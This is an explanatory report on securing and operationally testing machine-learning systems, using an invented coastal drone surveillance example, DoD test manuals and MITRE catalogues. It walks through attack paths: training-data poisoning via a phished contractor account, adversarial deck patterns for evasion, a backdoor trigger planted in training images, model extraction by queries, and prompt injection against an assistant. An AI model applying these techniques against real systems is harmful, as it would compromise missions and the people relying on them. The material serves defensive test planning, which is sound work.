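# Defence in depth for machine-learning systems: combining network security, encryption and data protection with model defences, and testing them in operation

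## What is being defended, and what an operational test asks

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from patterns in example data instead of following hand-written rules. An ML-enabled system is a system (sensors, networks, software, people) in which at least one such model does part of the work. It needs two kinds of protection. Its computers and radios face the same intruders as any others, so the usual cybersecurity controls apply, including separate networks, encryption, access rules and protection of stored data. The model also has weaknesses of its own, some of which an attacker can exploit without breaking into anything. Defences against these include training that hardens a model against manipulated inputs, checks on the training data, and detectors that flag odd inputs.

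People who know one family often do not know the other. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) mentions studies in which many machine-learning practitioners either did not know their algorithms' particular vulnerabilities or lacked the tools to assess them. Its *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) therefore puts training for developers first. Defence in depth brings both families into one set of layers. In an operational test, testers run the complete system with typical users, defenders, networks and threats to find out whether the mission still succeeds. The United States Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) has published the most detailed procedure for such tests, and its vocabulary is useful well outside the military.

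### An invented example: coastal surveillance

The following system is hypothetical, but its parts are common. Drones patrol a stretch of coast, each carrying a camera and a ship-recognition model that labels the vessels in view. An encrypted radio link carries the labels and images to a ground server, which stores the images and retrains the ship model on them every month. A language-model assistant ashore summarises the reports for analysts, who decide which ships to examine more closely.

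The loop between drones and server makes this system hard to defend. Images a drone takes in May can shape the model the drones use in June, so anyone who can put a boat in front of the camera has some influence, however slight, over the training data. The assistant is exposed in a different way, because outsiders may have written some of the text it reads, such as a ship's name or a radio message copied into a report. An attacker could use this for prompt injection, which means placing text in material a language model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction.

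NCSC advises designers to treat the model as one component among many, and to work out what happens to the rest of the system if the model's error rate jumps. Designers also need a way to notice the jump without relying on the model. This is difficult in the coastal system, because a drone that fails to recognise a smuggler's boat raises no alarm, and the analyst's screen looks the same as when there is no boat.

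### Four ways to attack a model

Attacks on models fall into four classes.

- Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output. A crew paints a pattern on the deck of a patrol boat, and the drone labels it a trawler.
- Poisoning means tampering with training, validation or test data so that the model or its evaluation goes wrong. An intruder on the ground server relabels pictures of one type of fast boat as fishing vessels, and next month's model lets those boats pass.
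- Model extraction means copying a model or its behaviour, often by sending it many queries. Someone recovers a crashed drone, shows its model thousands of pictures and trains a look-alike on the answers.
- Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. An adversary holding a leaked photograph finds the model oddly confident about it, and concludes that the photograph was among the server's stored images.

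Evasion and poisoning attacks cause the system to give wrong answers. Extraction and membership inference attacks leak information about the model or its training data without changing the system's answers, so accuracy tests cannot detect them.

An attacker can also use one attack to prepare another. With a copy of the ship model, they can test deck patterns until one works, then paint only that one. A similar model may be enough. NCSC describes transfer attacks, which an adversary develops on a surrogate model and then uses against the real one. These work particularly well when both models are built from the same publicly known model, such as when a developer adapts a free pre-trained model to save time and money.

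### Why layers help, and when they stop helping

Defence in depth uses several layers of protection, so that an attacker who gets past one still meets another. The case for it is strong with machine learning because the model's own defences are weak. In 2022, NCSC judged many of these defences imperfect or "untested outside of the research domain". It recommended using components that involve no machine learning, such as fixed if-then rules or a person who must approve an action, to limit the harm a bad output can do. NCSC also acknowledged that a rule tight enough to contain a misled model may remove much of the model's usefulness.

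How much several layers gain depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose that three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If a miss by one layer makes a miss by the others no more likely, the share of attacks that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause common to all three, such as one stolen password. That cause lets through 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1% of attacks. The remaining failures, 9% for each layer, are independent and coincide in 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09 ≈ 0.0007, or 0.07% of attacks. The total is about 1.07%, roughly eleven times the first figure, even though each layer measured alone still fails against 10% of attacks.

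The general form, for *n* layers that each miss a fraction *p* of attacks, with a fraction *s* of those misses due to the shared cause, is roughly

leakage = *s* × *p* + ((1 − *s*) × *p*)ⁿ.

The first term does not contain *n*, so adding layers does not reduce it. A fourth layer of the same quality, open to the same stolen password, lowers leakage from 1.07% to 1.01%, which is hardly worth buying. Keeping three layers and halving the shared fraction lowers it to about 0.59% without new equipment. Money usually goes to the extra layer because it can be bought, while finding shared causes takes tedious work with account lists and network diagrams.

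In the coastal system, one shared cause of failure might be an administrator's account that can open the image store, control the retraining job and set the input detector's threshold. NCSC suggests making the models themselves diverse, by combining different architectures or training them on different subsets of the data. That is sensible but limited, because three networks with different architectures will all learn from poisoned data if they train on the same poisoned image store.

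The percentages above are made up, and the calculation also overstates the protection because it treats attacks as random. An attacker who knows the defences can design an adaptive attack, which is one built around the defence it faces, and will look for the 1% of attacks that get through and use only those. The formula also ignores defence interactions, where one control changes the protection another gives. For instance, encryption can prevent a network monitor from reading traffic. Multiplying the miss rates from three separate product evaluations therefore gives a poorly supported estimate, and the layers need to be tested by attacking them together.

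### A laboratory score, an authorisation and an operational test

Three quite different exercises produce documents that a hurried manager might file under "tested".

A laboratory test measures a model against a dataset, sometimes with scripted attacks added. It is cheap and repeatable, and it is the right way to compare two versions of the ship model. However, it leaves out the radio link, the weather and the analyst working the night shift.

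In a control audit, assessors check the system's security measures, including whether encryption is on, who holds which account, and whether known software flaws remain unfixed. A responsible official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Formal acceptance is called the authorisation to operate, and it allows the system onto a network. The American defence department calls this procedure the Risk Management Framework. The procedure is necessary, but it tends to displace other steps. A defence test briefing published by the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA, 2021) reported that obtaining the authorisation had become the focus of contracts for developmental testing, which is done while a system is still being built, and that vulnerability scanning was high on the list of tasks.

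An operational test is about the mission. For the cyber portion, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) includes not just hardware and software but also operators, maintainers, network defenders, system administrators, the help desk, training, support documents, and any other systems that exchange information with the one under test. The help desk matters because strong encryption protects less if an attacker can get a password reset by phone.

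The Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024) sorts findings by whether the system and its people can prevent an attack from taking hold, mitigate the effect of a weakness that an attacker exploits, and recover during and after the mission. The cyber testing includes a cooperative assessment, in which testers look for weaknesses with the owner's help, and an adversarial assessment, in which a team acting as a realistic enemy attacks while users carry out the mission. The most important result is the mission effect, a measured change in how well users complete their task that is caused by an attack or by the response to it.

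In the example of the relabelled fast-boat pictures, a laboratory test that draws its pictures from the same store may give the model an excellent score, because the model was trained on the same wrong labels. The auditor finds the encryption on and the account list in order, because the intruder used a valid account. In the operational test, a fast boat comes round the headland and the drone reports a fishing vessel. The analysts either catch the error by some other means or let the boat through.

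The audit is still needed, and information should pass between it and the operational test. The Department of Defense requires programmes to put cyber test results into the security assessment report, the risk assessment report and the list of planned fixes, which authorising officials rely on. An authorisation that was reasonable when it was granted may look less so after adversarial testing.

The boundaries between kinds of test are also less firm than these descriptions suggest. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on developmental testing, already calls for measuring how people and machines work together and whether users trust the system to the right degree, on the ground that finding such problems late means costly rework. The department, now the Department of War, has since issued a manual on the cyber side of developmental testing, *Cyber Developmental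 Test and Evaluation* (2026). The Pentagon's independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), wants to go further. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the director proposes to greatly reduce, or even eliminate, the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing, and to draw on data from the Risk Management Framework as well. Finding faults earlier is valuable, but an operational test of a learned model depends on some separation, because a developer who has seen the test data can, even without bad intent, build a model that suits it.

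### What DoD Manual 5000.101 requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), in force since 9 December 2024, was written specifically for these systems. Its main requirement is that testers evaluate the model together with the rest of the system and the people who use it. They must assess how well users can predict what the system will do, and whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time. They must also consider what happens when engineers compress or convert a model to run on different hardware. This matters for the coastal drones because the version that fits on a small onboard computer may not behave like the one that did well on the server. If a system contains several models, the test strategy must cover each of them and their combined results.

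Developers have training data, validation data for tuning, and a test dataset that they share with the testers. The manual also requires an independent test dataset that shares no records with the others and that the developers never see. This dataset must represent real operations and include conditions that the training data lacked. Test plans must also state when and how often a model trains, including whether it trains during the test. For a ship model that changes every month, this information establishes which version the results describe.

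The manual requires testing to include data poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction, but its glossary only partly matches the four classes above. Poisoning and evasion correspond well enough. The glossary defines "interrogation" as questioning or querying an AI system to obtain information, which is useful for both extraction and membership inference. It defines "extraction" as using AI techniques to retrieve information or features from data, which is unrelated to stealing a model. Membership inference does not appear. A team could follow the glossary exactly and never try to copy the ship model, so it should write its own definitions into the test plan.

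The requirement is also oddly placed. It appears in the paragraph on live-fire testing, which exposes a system to real threats to see whether it survives, but not in the paragraph on operational testing. In practice, one event can serve both purposes, because the Department of Defense tells operational testers to collect survivability data during their events. But a programme that plans the two separately could run its operational test without attacking the model.

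The manual's largest gap is its scope. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and expressly excludes reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), generative AI and "other advanced types of AI". The Department of Defense promises an update when test procedures for them mature. Oddly, the manual's instructions to planners still include allowing for hallucinations, which its glossary defines as a fault of generated content.

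That update had not appeared by the summer of 2026. The Department of War's official list of manuals, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, has entries as late as 10 July 2026 and shows 5000.101 with its original date and no change. A revision may be near. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, had recommended changes to the department's testing policies, and the status notes to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) record a plan, as of March 2026, to revise them by the end of that year. DOT&E also promised in March to "reexamine and overhaul T&E policy, guidance, and manuals". Neither commitment mentions generative AI specifically, and GAO's recommendations are about involving testers earlier, testing repeatedly and getting feedback from users.

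Meanwhile, the excluded kind of AI has gone into service. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through the Maven Smart System during Operation Epic Fury. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), the department had 378 reported uses of AI as of February 2026. The uses GAO examined included agentic AI, models that carry out tasks through a series of their own actions.

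DOT&E, the office responsible for the manual, has also shrunk. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the Secretary of Defense ordered it in May 2025 to drop functions that the law does not require. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), citing GAO's review, reports that the office was ordered to cut its authorised civilian positions from 126 to 30, that the number had partly recovered to 45 by September 2025, and that the programmes under its oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year. The cuts eliminated the directorate that handled policy and emerging technologies, although new units for cyber and space grew faster than most of the office. GAO found a higher risk of undocumented faults reaching troops, but no confirmed case of this happening.

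In the coastal system, the manual covers the ship model, including its monthly retraining. Only the general rules for software and cyber testing cover the assistant. Those rules apply to every defence system but contain no procedure for a model that reads a stranger's text and may follow instructions in it. The analysts see the output of both models on one screen and have no reason to know that different test rules apply to each.

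## Setting the system boundary and tracing attack paths

When test planning starts, most programmes already have a documented boundary around the equipment and software that the authorisation to operate covers. This boundary helps with accountability because every item inside it has an owner and a signature. It is less useful for planning a test, because some of the routes attackers can take into an ML-enabled system start outside it, such as at a contractor's desk or on the deck of a ship.

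### Deciding what belongs inside

The Department of War's manual on cyber developmental testing defines the system under test as whatever the test focuses on, "including representative users, maintenance devices, and other periphery equipment". The manual also uses a wider concept, mission-relevant terrain in cyberspace, which covers every device, link, service and program that a critical asset needs to work, including those outside the department's own networks.

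To apply these definitions to a learned model, planners can ask whether somebody who controlled a given part could change what the analyst sees, or copy the model or its data. If so, the part belongs in the test, whoever owns it. In the coastal system, this includes several things that planners might otherwise leave out.

| Part | What an attacker gains by controlling it | Likely excuse for leaving it out |
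|---|---|---|
| Training image store | Influence over next month's model | It is only an archive |
| Labelling contractor | Influence over the labels the model learns from | Another company employs the staff |
| Model files | A copy to practise on, or a swapped model on every drone | They look like data, not software |
| Retraining pipeline | A trusted route for sending any model to the fleet | It is a development tool |
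| Cameras and other sensors | False pictures | Hardware engineers test them separately |
| Interfaces, such as the feed of ship names | Text that the assistant will read | Another agency runs the feed |
| Maintenance laptops | Direct access to a drone's computer, avoiding the radio link | Many systems share them |
| Cloud host | The stored images and the retraining job | The provider has its own certificate |

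Including a component in the system boundary is useful only if the programme has the right to test it. The Department of War therefore wants contracts to give the government physical access to contractor facilities, development environments and cloud infrastructure. A small labelling firm whose staff work from home may find that hard to grant, so it is best to ask before signing the contract. The manual also forbids planners from excluding a component on the grounds that they know it will fail.

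The sea cannot be inside the system boundary, so the coastal system's boundary is at the front of the camera lens. Everything beyond the lens is untrusted input, and testers should treat it as suspiciously as a web developer treats text typed into a form.

Other systems remain outside the boundary but exchange data with the system under test. The *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) requires a written agreement for each such connection, describing what passes between the two systems and on whose authority. One reason is that defenders might otherwise mistake the AI system's activity, such as a retraining job that copies a month of images overnight, for an intruder stealing data.

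### What a model can inherit from its host

Control inheritance means that one component relies on protection that another already provides. To apply it, DoD divides an AI system into the model and an infrastructure layer, which is the hardware, operating system or cloud service that hosts the model. The infrastructure layer needs an authorisation to operate, whereas the model goes through a lighter procedure called Assess Only instead. The model's evidence, such as change records and test results, becomes part of the host's authorisation package. The environment where developers train the model also needs authorisation.

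DoD compares the host to a "security wrapper" that supplies computing power and security monitoring. Its tables for the design and development stages show roughly which controls the wrapper covers. Controls over physical access, wireless access and cryptographic keys are priorities for the infrastructure layer only. Provenance (records of where something came from), threat modelling and some integrity checks are priorities for the model only. Access rules, network boundary protection, penetration testing and monitoring appear under both.

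For the ship model, the programme can rely on the host's locked doors and key management, but it needs its own evidence of where the model's pictures and labels came from. The host and the programme share responsibility for access rules, because the host can limit who logs in to the server, but the programme still has to decide who may overwrite a model file.

Securing the host does not ensure that labels are correct. An integrity check can establish that a model file has not changed since release, but it will also pass a model trained on poisoned data and then protect that faulty model from alteration. Host security also does not help the model recognise a boat in unfamiliar paint.

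Inheritance also affects what happens when the model changes. According to DoD, adding a model to an approved system will typically not require a new authorisation, although the authorising official makes the final decision and a change in risk should trigger reauthorisation. The coastal system could therefore deploy twelve new ship models a year under one authorisation. Ordinary security scans would not help the official spot a change in risk, because a poisoned model and a sound one can be the same type of file running on the same software. DoD concedes that there is no general rule for how much security evidence a model needs. The guide also advises data scientists to retest the model after administrators harden the host, in case the changes have affected it.

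Bought-in services complicate the division. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes the controls on such services as typically "hybrid". The provider implements part of a control and the customer implements the rest, and somebody has to record who is responsible for each part. If the coastal assistant runs on a rented service, the provider may patch the servers, but the customer must decide which reports the assistant can read.

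### Assessing risk to the mission, step by step

A mission-based cyber risk assessment ranks possible attacks by the harm they would do to the mission, whereas a vulnerability scan ranks flaws by technical severity. A scan could therefore put a severe flaw in an office printer above a minor one in the image store.

The Department of War gives this job to a cyber working group, which the programme must set up before its first request for proposals or contract commitment. The group first maps the attack surface, which is every place where an attacker could try to get in or interfere. Its diagram shows components, communication paths and areas where an insider could do damage. The group and the security engineers then break the mission into functions and mark the essential ones. For the coastal system, recognising fast boats is essential, while archiving old reports probably is not.

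The manual sets seven minimum inputs for the assessment:

- the system's design, including its critical functions, data flows and maintenance processes
- current intelligence on attackers' means, opportunities and motives
- the map of the attack surface
- known vulnerabilities, including those in the bill of materials, which lists the components the system is built from
- earlier risk assessments, test results and lists of unfixed problems
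- the incident response plan
- the missions and scenarios that the group has chosen to examine.

The incident response plan for a learned model deserves more attention than it usually gets. It should state who may withdraw a suspect model and whether an earlier version is still available to replace it.

The group then analyses attack paths. Starting from a point on the attack surface, it works out the steps an attacker might take to reach a critical function and looks for the weaknesses that would allow each step. The manual requires a collaborative wargame as part of this analysis. Defensive and adversarial cyber specialists, operators and system design engineers must take part, and network defenders, developers, intelligence staff and maintainers join if available. One person proposes a move, another explains what the operators would notice, and an engineer may point out that the move is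 impossible. The manual names the department's *Cyber Table Top Guide* as one method but allows others.

The group then reports detailed attack scenarios, a ranked list of potential vulnerabilities, and recommendations for fixes and tests. Testers can use the ranking to decide where to start, but in the manual's words it should "inform, and not limit" what they try. The group repeats the exercise when the system, the threat or the mission changes.

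A ranking depends on likelihood as well as harm, and ordinary intrusions have become more likely. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September, with attackers combining hacking frameworks and cheap open models to work faster, more persistently and at lower cost. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. A week later, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) added that progress in frontier models, the most capable ones, "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

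The Department of War's manual gives the working group little guidance on attacks against AI itself. Its table of attack-surface elements has a single row for AI and big-data applications together, with three short entries: poisoning of training data and model parameters, "susceptibility of altered analytics and other attacks", and model extraction. Commercial cloud services get five entries, most of them more specific. Evasion, membership inference and prompt injection do not appear by name. The glossary defines data poisoning but not altered analytics or model extraction. The department presents the table as examples, so a group may add to it, but a group short of time will probably copy the row unchanged.

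The manual calls for AI experts in the working group "as appropriate", but does not list them among those who must attend the wargame. If the person who runs the retraining job is absent, the players may not know that an edited picture in the store can affect a drone within a month.

The manual also leaves the scope of the assessment unclear. It describes the assessment as dealing with cyber events, but tells the group to focus on cyberspace threats. It defines a cyberspace threat in terms of unauthorised access, destruction, disclosure or modification of information, and denial of service. Paint on a boat fits that definition badly. Its definition of a cyberspace event is wider and covers any condition that may alter the system's behaviour and cost it a capability. The group should adopt the wider definition in writing at its first meeting, or someone may dismiss the painted deck as a problem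 for the camera engineers.

### One path from two catalogues

MITRE maintains two public catalogues that help network specialists and data scientists describe the same attack. ATT&CK covers what intruders do in ordinary computer networks. ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems, drawing on real incidents and demonstrations by researchers. Both sort behaviour into tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them.

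Kressel and colleagues describe ATLAS as of April 2025, when it had fourteen tactics. Two of them, gaining access to a model and staging an attack on it, are specific to machine learning. They also identify twelve techniques that ATLAS shares with ATT&CK, including phishing and "valid accounts", which means logging in with genuine credentials. An analyst can use these shared techniques to move between the catalogues, for example by tracing a break-in with ATT&CK as far as the misuse of a valid account, then continuing in ATLAS when the intruder reaches the training data.

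*Odyssey*, an earlier MITRE report (Winder, Jubinski and colleagues, 2021), links each kind of attack to a stage in a model's life. Poisoning happens during development, tampering with a finished model can happen at any time after training, and evasion happens once the model is in use. In the coastal system, all of these are possible on the same day, because one month's model is flying while the next one trains.

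SAFE-AI then links attacks to defences. Kressel and colleagues start with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue of controls, which is standard for American federal agencies, and select 100 that AI may affect. In their main table, the rows are threats and the columns are four parts of the system: the environment (infrastructure and network), the AI platform (software), the model and the data. Each cell lists the relevant controls, and a final note describes the risk that remains. An assessor can quickly see where a threat has no listed control. A listed control is relevant to the threat but may not stop the attack. The mapping also omits defences that are missing from NIST's catalogue, such as robust training.

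### Path one: a stolen contractor account

Suppose a labelling company pays people to name the ships in the drones' pictures. An attack might take the following steps, each beginning with its ATLAS technique if it has one.

1. *Phishing.* The attacker sends a labeller to a false login page and collects the password.
2. *Valid accounts.* The attacker signs in to the labelling portal as that person.
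3. *Data from information repositories.* The attacker browses the image store and picks out one type of fast boat.
4. *Poison training data.* Over three weeks the attacker retouches several hundred pictures of these boats and labels them as fishing vessels.
5. The retraining job builds a new model from the altered pictures, signs it and sends it to the drones over the encrypted link.
6. *Erode model integrity.* The drones report fast boats as fishing vessels, and one of the boats lands its cargo.

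The first three techniques are in both catalogues, and the later two are only in ATLAS. A network specialist who stopped at step 3 would record the theft of some photographs of boats, which seems minor. Step 5 has no technique listed because the attacker does nothing at that point, and the damage is delivered by the owner's own pipeline with a valid signature.

The number of pictures the attacker must alter is uncertain. Winder and colleagues describe an experiment in which tampering with 1% of the training messages made a spam filter useless. A ship model may be more or less sensitive, but this attacker needs it to fail on only one type of boat.

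### Path two: a painted deck

The second attacker mounts a transfer attack without logging in to anything. They use a public ship-recognition model to find a pattern that disguises a patrol boat as a trawler, then paint it on the boat's deck. ATLAS has techniques for all of this, including acquiring public models, crafting adversarial data and evading a model. The preparation takes place on the attacker's own computer and boat. When the drone passes over, its undamaged camera takes a genuine picture, the model gives the wrong label, and the encrypted link carries that label ashore intact.

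Winder and colleagues describe related results in the physical world. Researchers printed patterned glasses that defeated a face-recognition system, and others made images that still fooled a model after being printed and photographed again. These results make the attack plausible, but they don't show how often it would succeed, because a drone sees a deck from much farther away, through haze and from changing angles.

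The two paths meet very different layers.

| Layer | Stolen account | Painted deck |
|---|---|---|
| Login and access rules | Meets them, with a genuine password | Bypasses |
| Network separation | Meets it, and uses the permitted route | Bypasses |
| Encryption | Meets it, but the account has access | Bypasses |
| Account and traffic monitoring | Meets it | Bypasses |
| Signing of model files | Meets it, but the pipeline signs the bad model | Bypasses |
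| Checks on training data | Meets them | Bypasses |
| Independent test dataset | Meets it before release | Meets it only if the data include such patterns |
| Robust training | Gains little protection from it | Meets it |
| Input detector | Probably passes, since the boats look normal | Meets it |
| Second sensor, such as radar | Meets it | Meets it |
| Analyst | Meets the analyst | Meets the analyst |

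The first five rows are ordinary cybersecurity, and the painted deck bypasses all of them. The table in SAFE-AI supports this. Against model evasion, Kressel and colleagues list no controls for the environment (which includes the network), the model or the data. They list three for the software platform: monitoring accounts for unusual use, detecting unsanctioned information and validating inputs. Account monitoring does not stop someone without an account, and they concede that carefully crafted input "is difficult to prevent".

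Another row, on physical breaches, explicitly mentions deceptive patches. The only control it lists is detecting tampering with components, but this attacker has not tampered with any. The DoD guide is no more specific. It includes evasion among 23 threats to deployed systems and gives one set of remedies for all of them: configuration control, identification, cryptography, contingency planning, scanning and monitoring.

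Only the layers on an attack path can reduce the share of attacks that get through along it. Suppose, with invented figures, that robust training fails against half of all painted patterns, the input detector misses half of the patterns that get past training, and radar and analysts together miss 80% of those that get past the detector. The share that gets through is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2, or one boat in five. Spending more on firewalls would not lower that share, because they are not on this path.

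An attacker can also combine the two paths. Winder and colleagues describe "BadNets", models that researchers trained on malicious data to misbehave only on inputs the attacker had chosen. In one case, a sticker on a stop sign made the model classify it as a speed limit sign. In the coastal version, an intruder with the labeller's password adds a small orange square to some pictures of fast boats and labels them as trawlers. The new model still recognises fast boats without the square, so it does well in accuracy tests. Months later, a smuggler paints an orange square on the deck of a fast boat, and the model labels it a trawler. The Department of War tells testers to assess attacks that exploit several weaknesses and paths at once. The working group should therefore draw this attack as a single path, because the network team would see only some odd edits and the camera team only an orange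 square.

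## Choosing network, encryption and storage controls

Ordinary security controls can make it much harder to steal a ship-recognition model, corrupt its training pictures or swap its files, but they cannot stop someone painting the deck of a boat to fool it. Each control blocks some steps of an attack and leaves others open, so the people running a programme need to know which steps they are paying to block.

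### Separate networks and zero trust

Network segmentation divides a network into zones and lets traffic cross between them only at controlled points, usually firewalls that allow a short list of connections and refuse everything else. In the coastal system, the radio gateway, the image store, the retraining job and the analysts' computers could each have a zone, with another for the labelling portal because outside staff use it. An intruder who takes over an analyst's computer through a malicious attachment still cannot reach the model files directly, because the firewall allows no connection to them from the analysts' zone.

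Segmentation therefore hinders poisoning and model theft by intruders who enter a part of the network with no allowed connection to the data or model, but not by anyone who can use an allowed connection. The labelling portal has to send labels to the image store, and the firewall will let false labels through along with true ones. Camera pictures and queries through the normal interface also use connections that must stay open.

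Older networks often let machines inside a zone trust one another. Under zero trust, the server checks the user, the device and the permission for every request, even when the request comes from inside the same zone. *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends this approach for the data used in AI systems. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote the guidance with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

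NIST (2026) gives more specific advice in its outline of a control overlay, which adapts the standard catalogue of security controls to one kind of system. It suggests separate, unshared identities for training pipelines, the services that run the finished model and the programs that monitor it. Each service account should have access only to the datasets, model files and computing resources it needs.

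In the coastal system, this would let the labelling portal add labels but not edit pictures. The attacker with the labeller's stolen password could no longer retouch several hundred photographs of fast boats. They could still label those boats as fishing vessels, but a second labeller who looked at the untouched pictures would have a fair chance of noticing.

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) proposes priorities for security measures on a scale from 1, the most urgent, to 3. For securing AI systems, it gives priority 1 to managing identities and to least privilege, which means allowing each person or program only the access its job requires. It gives priority 2 to protecting networks from unauthorised access. That order makes sense for the labelling portal, where the attacker arrives by an allowed route and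 only the account's permissions limit the damage.

### Mutual authentication

Mutual authentication requires both ends of a connection to prove their identity, whereas usually only the website does so when a browser opens a secure site. Each drone and each server holds a private key and a certificate from an authority that the programme trusts. When they connect, each checks that the other holds the private key that matches its certificate. A hostile transmitter therefore cannot pose as a drone to upload poisoned pictures, or as the server to send a drone a false model.

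The protection depends on who holds the keys, and each drone carries its own. Someone who recovers a crashed drone may be able to extract its key and connect as that drone until the programme revokes the certificate. A tamper-resistant chip makes the key harder to copy, and short-lived certificates leave less time to use it, but neither helps against evasion attacks.

### Query limits

An attacker who copies a model through its normal interface needs a lot of answers, and a query limit caps how many each account can get. Suppose that partner agencies can send their own pictures to the ship model on the ground server, with a limit of 1,000 a day for each account, and that a useful copy needs 100,000 queries. The time the attacker needs is

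days = queries needed ÷ (daily limit × number of accounts).

With one account, that is 100,000 ÷ 1,000 = 100 days. With fifty accounts, it is 100,000 ÷ 50,000 = 2 days.

The limit is therefore only as strong as the procedure for opening accounts. If anyone with an email address can register, an attacker may be able to open fifty accounts in an afternoon. If the programme checks each person's identity, the attacker has to recruit fifty people or steal their access. The programme could also cap the total number of queries from all outside accounts. At 5,000 queries a day, the extraction would take at least 20 days however many accounts the attacker has. However, an attacker could use up the shared allowance every morning and lock out the honest agencies.

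Monthly retraining may give only limited protection against extraction. An extraction that lasts 100 days will collect answers from four or five versions of the ship model, but those versions presumably give the same answers for most ships, so the combined answers may still be enough to train a good copy.

Some attacks need few queries or none. Testing whether one photograph was in the training data may take only a handful. Someone who uses a public model to develop a pattern to paint on a boat's deck sends no queries to the real model until the boat sails. The query limit also no longer applies if the attacker has the device running the model. An attacker who recovers a drone that processes ten pictures a second can run 100,000 queries on its model in under three hours.

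There is little official advice on query limits. NSA's ten recommended practices do not include them. Megas and colleagues include outside guidance on rate limits in a list of references. NIST mentions "uncontrolled queries" under denial of service and suggests watching for possible attempts to extract information. None of these sources gives a specific limit. A programme can set its own by recording how many queries honest users send in a busy month and placing the cap somewhat above that.

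### Encryption in storage and in transit

Encryption makes data unreadable to anyone without the key. For stored data, the NSA recommends AES-256, a standard cipher that experts consider resistant to quantum computers. It also recommends storage devices that meet the American standard for cryptographic modules. For data in transit, it recommends AES-256 or post-quantum encryption, used with protocols such as TLS, which also protects web traffic.

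Encrypting stored data protects it from a thief who takes the disk but not the key. This is harder on a drone, which has to decrypt its own model when it starts, so the programme team has to decide whether to store the key on board or send it by radio. If the key is on board, whoever recovers the drone may get both the key and the model. If the key is sent by radio, the server can withhold it from a missing drone, but a drone that restarts out of range will have no working model.

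The model file is worth this effort. According to Megas and colleagues, a model is generally as sensitive as the data it was trained on and the data it can reach while running. By that rule, each drone carries a file as sensitive as the image store, which nobody would willingly fly over the sea.

Encryption on the radio link stops an eavesdropper from reading pictures, and the integrity checks in a protocol such as TLS detect changes made in transit. An observer may still learn something from the size and timing of the messages. Neither form of encryption stops evasion or the attacker who has the labeller's password.

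Backups are also part of storage security, and they matter more than usual for a system that learns. Megas and colleagues recommend protected, regularly tested backups of validated models, clean training datasets and configuration files, so that an organisation can recover quickly from poisoning. The backups have to go back to before the poisoning began. If an attacker alters pictures for three weeks before anyone notices, a programme that keeps only two weeks of backups has no clean copy.

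### Trusted execution environments

A computer normally has to decrypt data before working on it, and an administrator or an intruder on the same machine may then be able to read it. NSA recommends protecting data during processing as well. It warns that the computation required may limit some privacy-preserving techniques, including differential privacy, which adds noise to mask individual records. Its guidance gives no figures for this overhead, but researchers have now measured some of it.

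In a trusted execution environment, the processor isolates a program's memory so that the operating system and the cloud provider's staff cannot read it. The hardware can also sign a statement identifying the running software, a step called attestation. The owner releases the decryption key only after checking this statement. Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the GPU has to provide the same protection as the main processor.

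Confidential computing now slows language models fairly little. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek and Copik (2025) of ETH Zurich found that it reduced throughput, the amount of work done per second, by 4–8% on Nvidia's H100 GPU. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a loss of about 1–3% on the newer B200 with well-configured software. They ran each test with and without protection on the same machine, which is a sound way to isolate its effect. Both work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from a low figure, but the ETH Zurich result on the older chip makes theirs believable.

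In the same experiments, the loss was 30–40% with stock software, which Asad and Grunseid attribute to avoidable configuration choices. To restore the original capacity, an operator needs 1 ÷ (1 − loss) times as much hardware, which is 3% more for a 3% loss. A programme that buys protected servers without testing the configuration could lose 40% of its capacity and need 67% more hardware.

The slowdown also depends on how the system is used. Part of it is a fixed delay for each operation between the main processor and the GPU, which matters less when the GPU handles many requests together. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on Nvidia's H200 and notes that all input and output requires extra copying between trusted and untrusted memory. The coastal assistant may summarise one report at a time on a quiet night, so its slowdown could be well above the best published figure. If work is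 spread over several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them slows the system further.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) treats the matter as a question of how much spare throughput and response time an operator should reserve. It also cites earlier work in which systems without this protection switched between models faster. That would matter if the ground server alternated between the assistant and the ship model. All of these measurements come from language models on data-centre hardware, so they provide little evidence about a ship model on a drone's small computer.

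Trusted hardware protects the images and the model from the people who run the host and from an intruder who has taken over its operating system, although researchers have attacked the hardware itself. It does not block attacks that use the model as intended. Someone with an account can still try to copy the model from its answers, and a protected training job will still learn from poisoned images.

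### Homomorphic encryption

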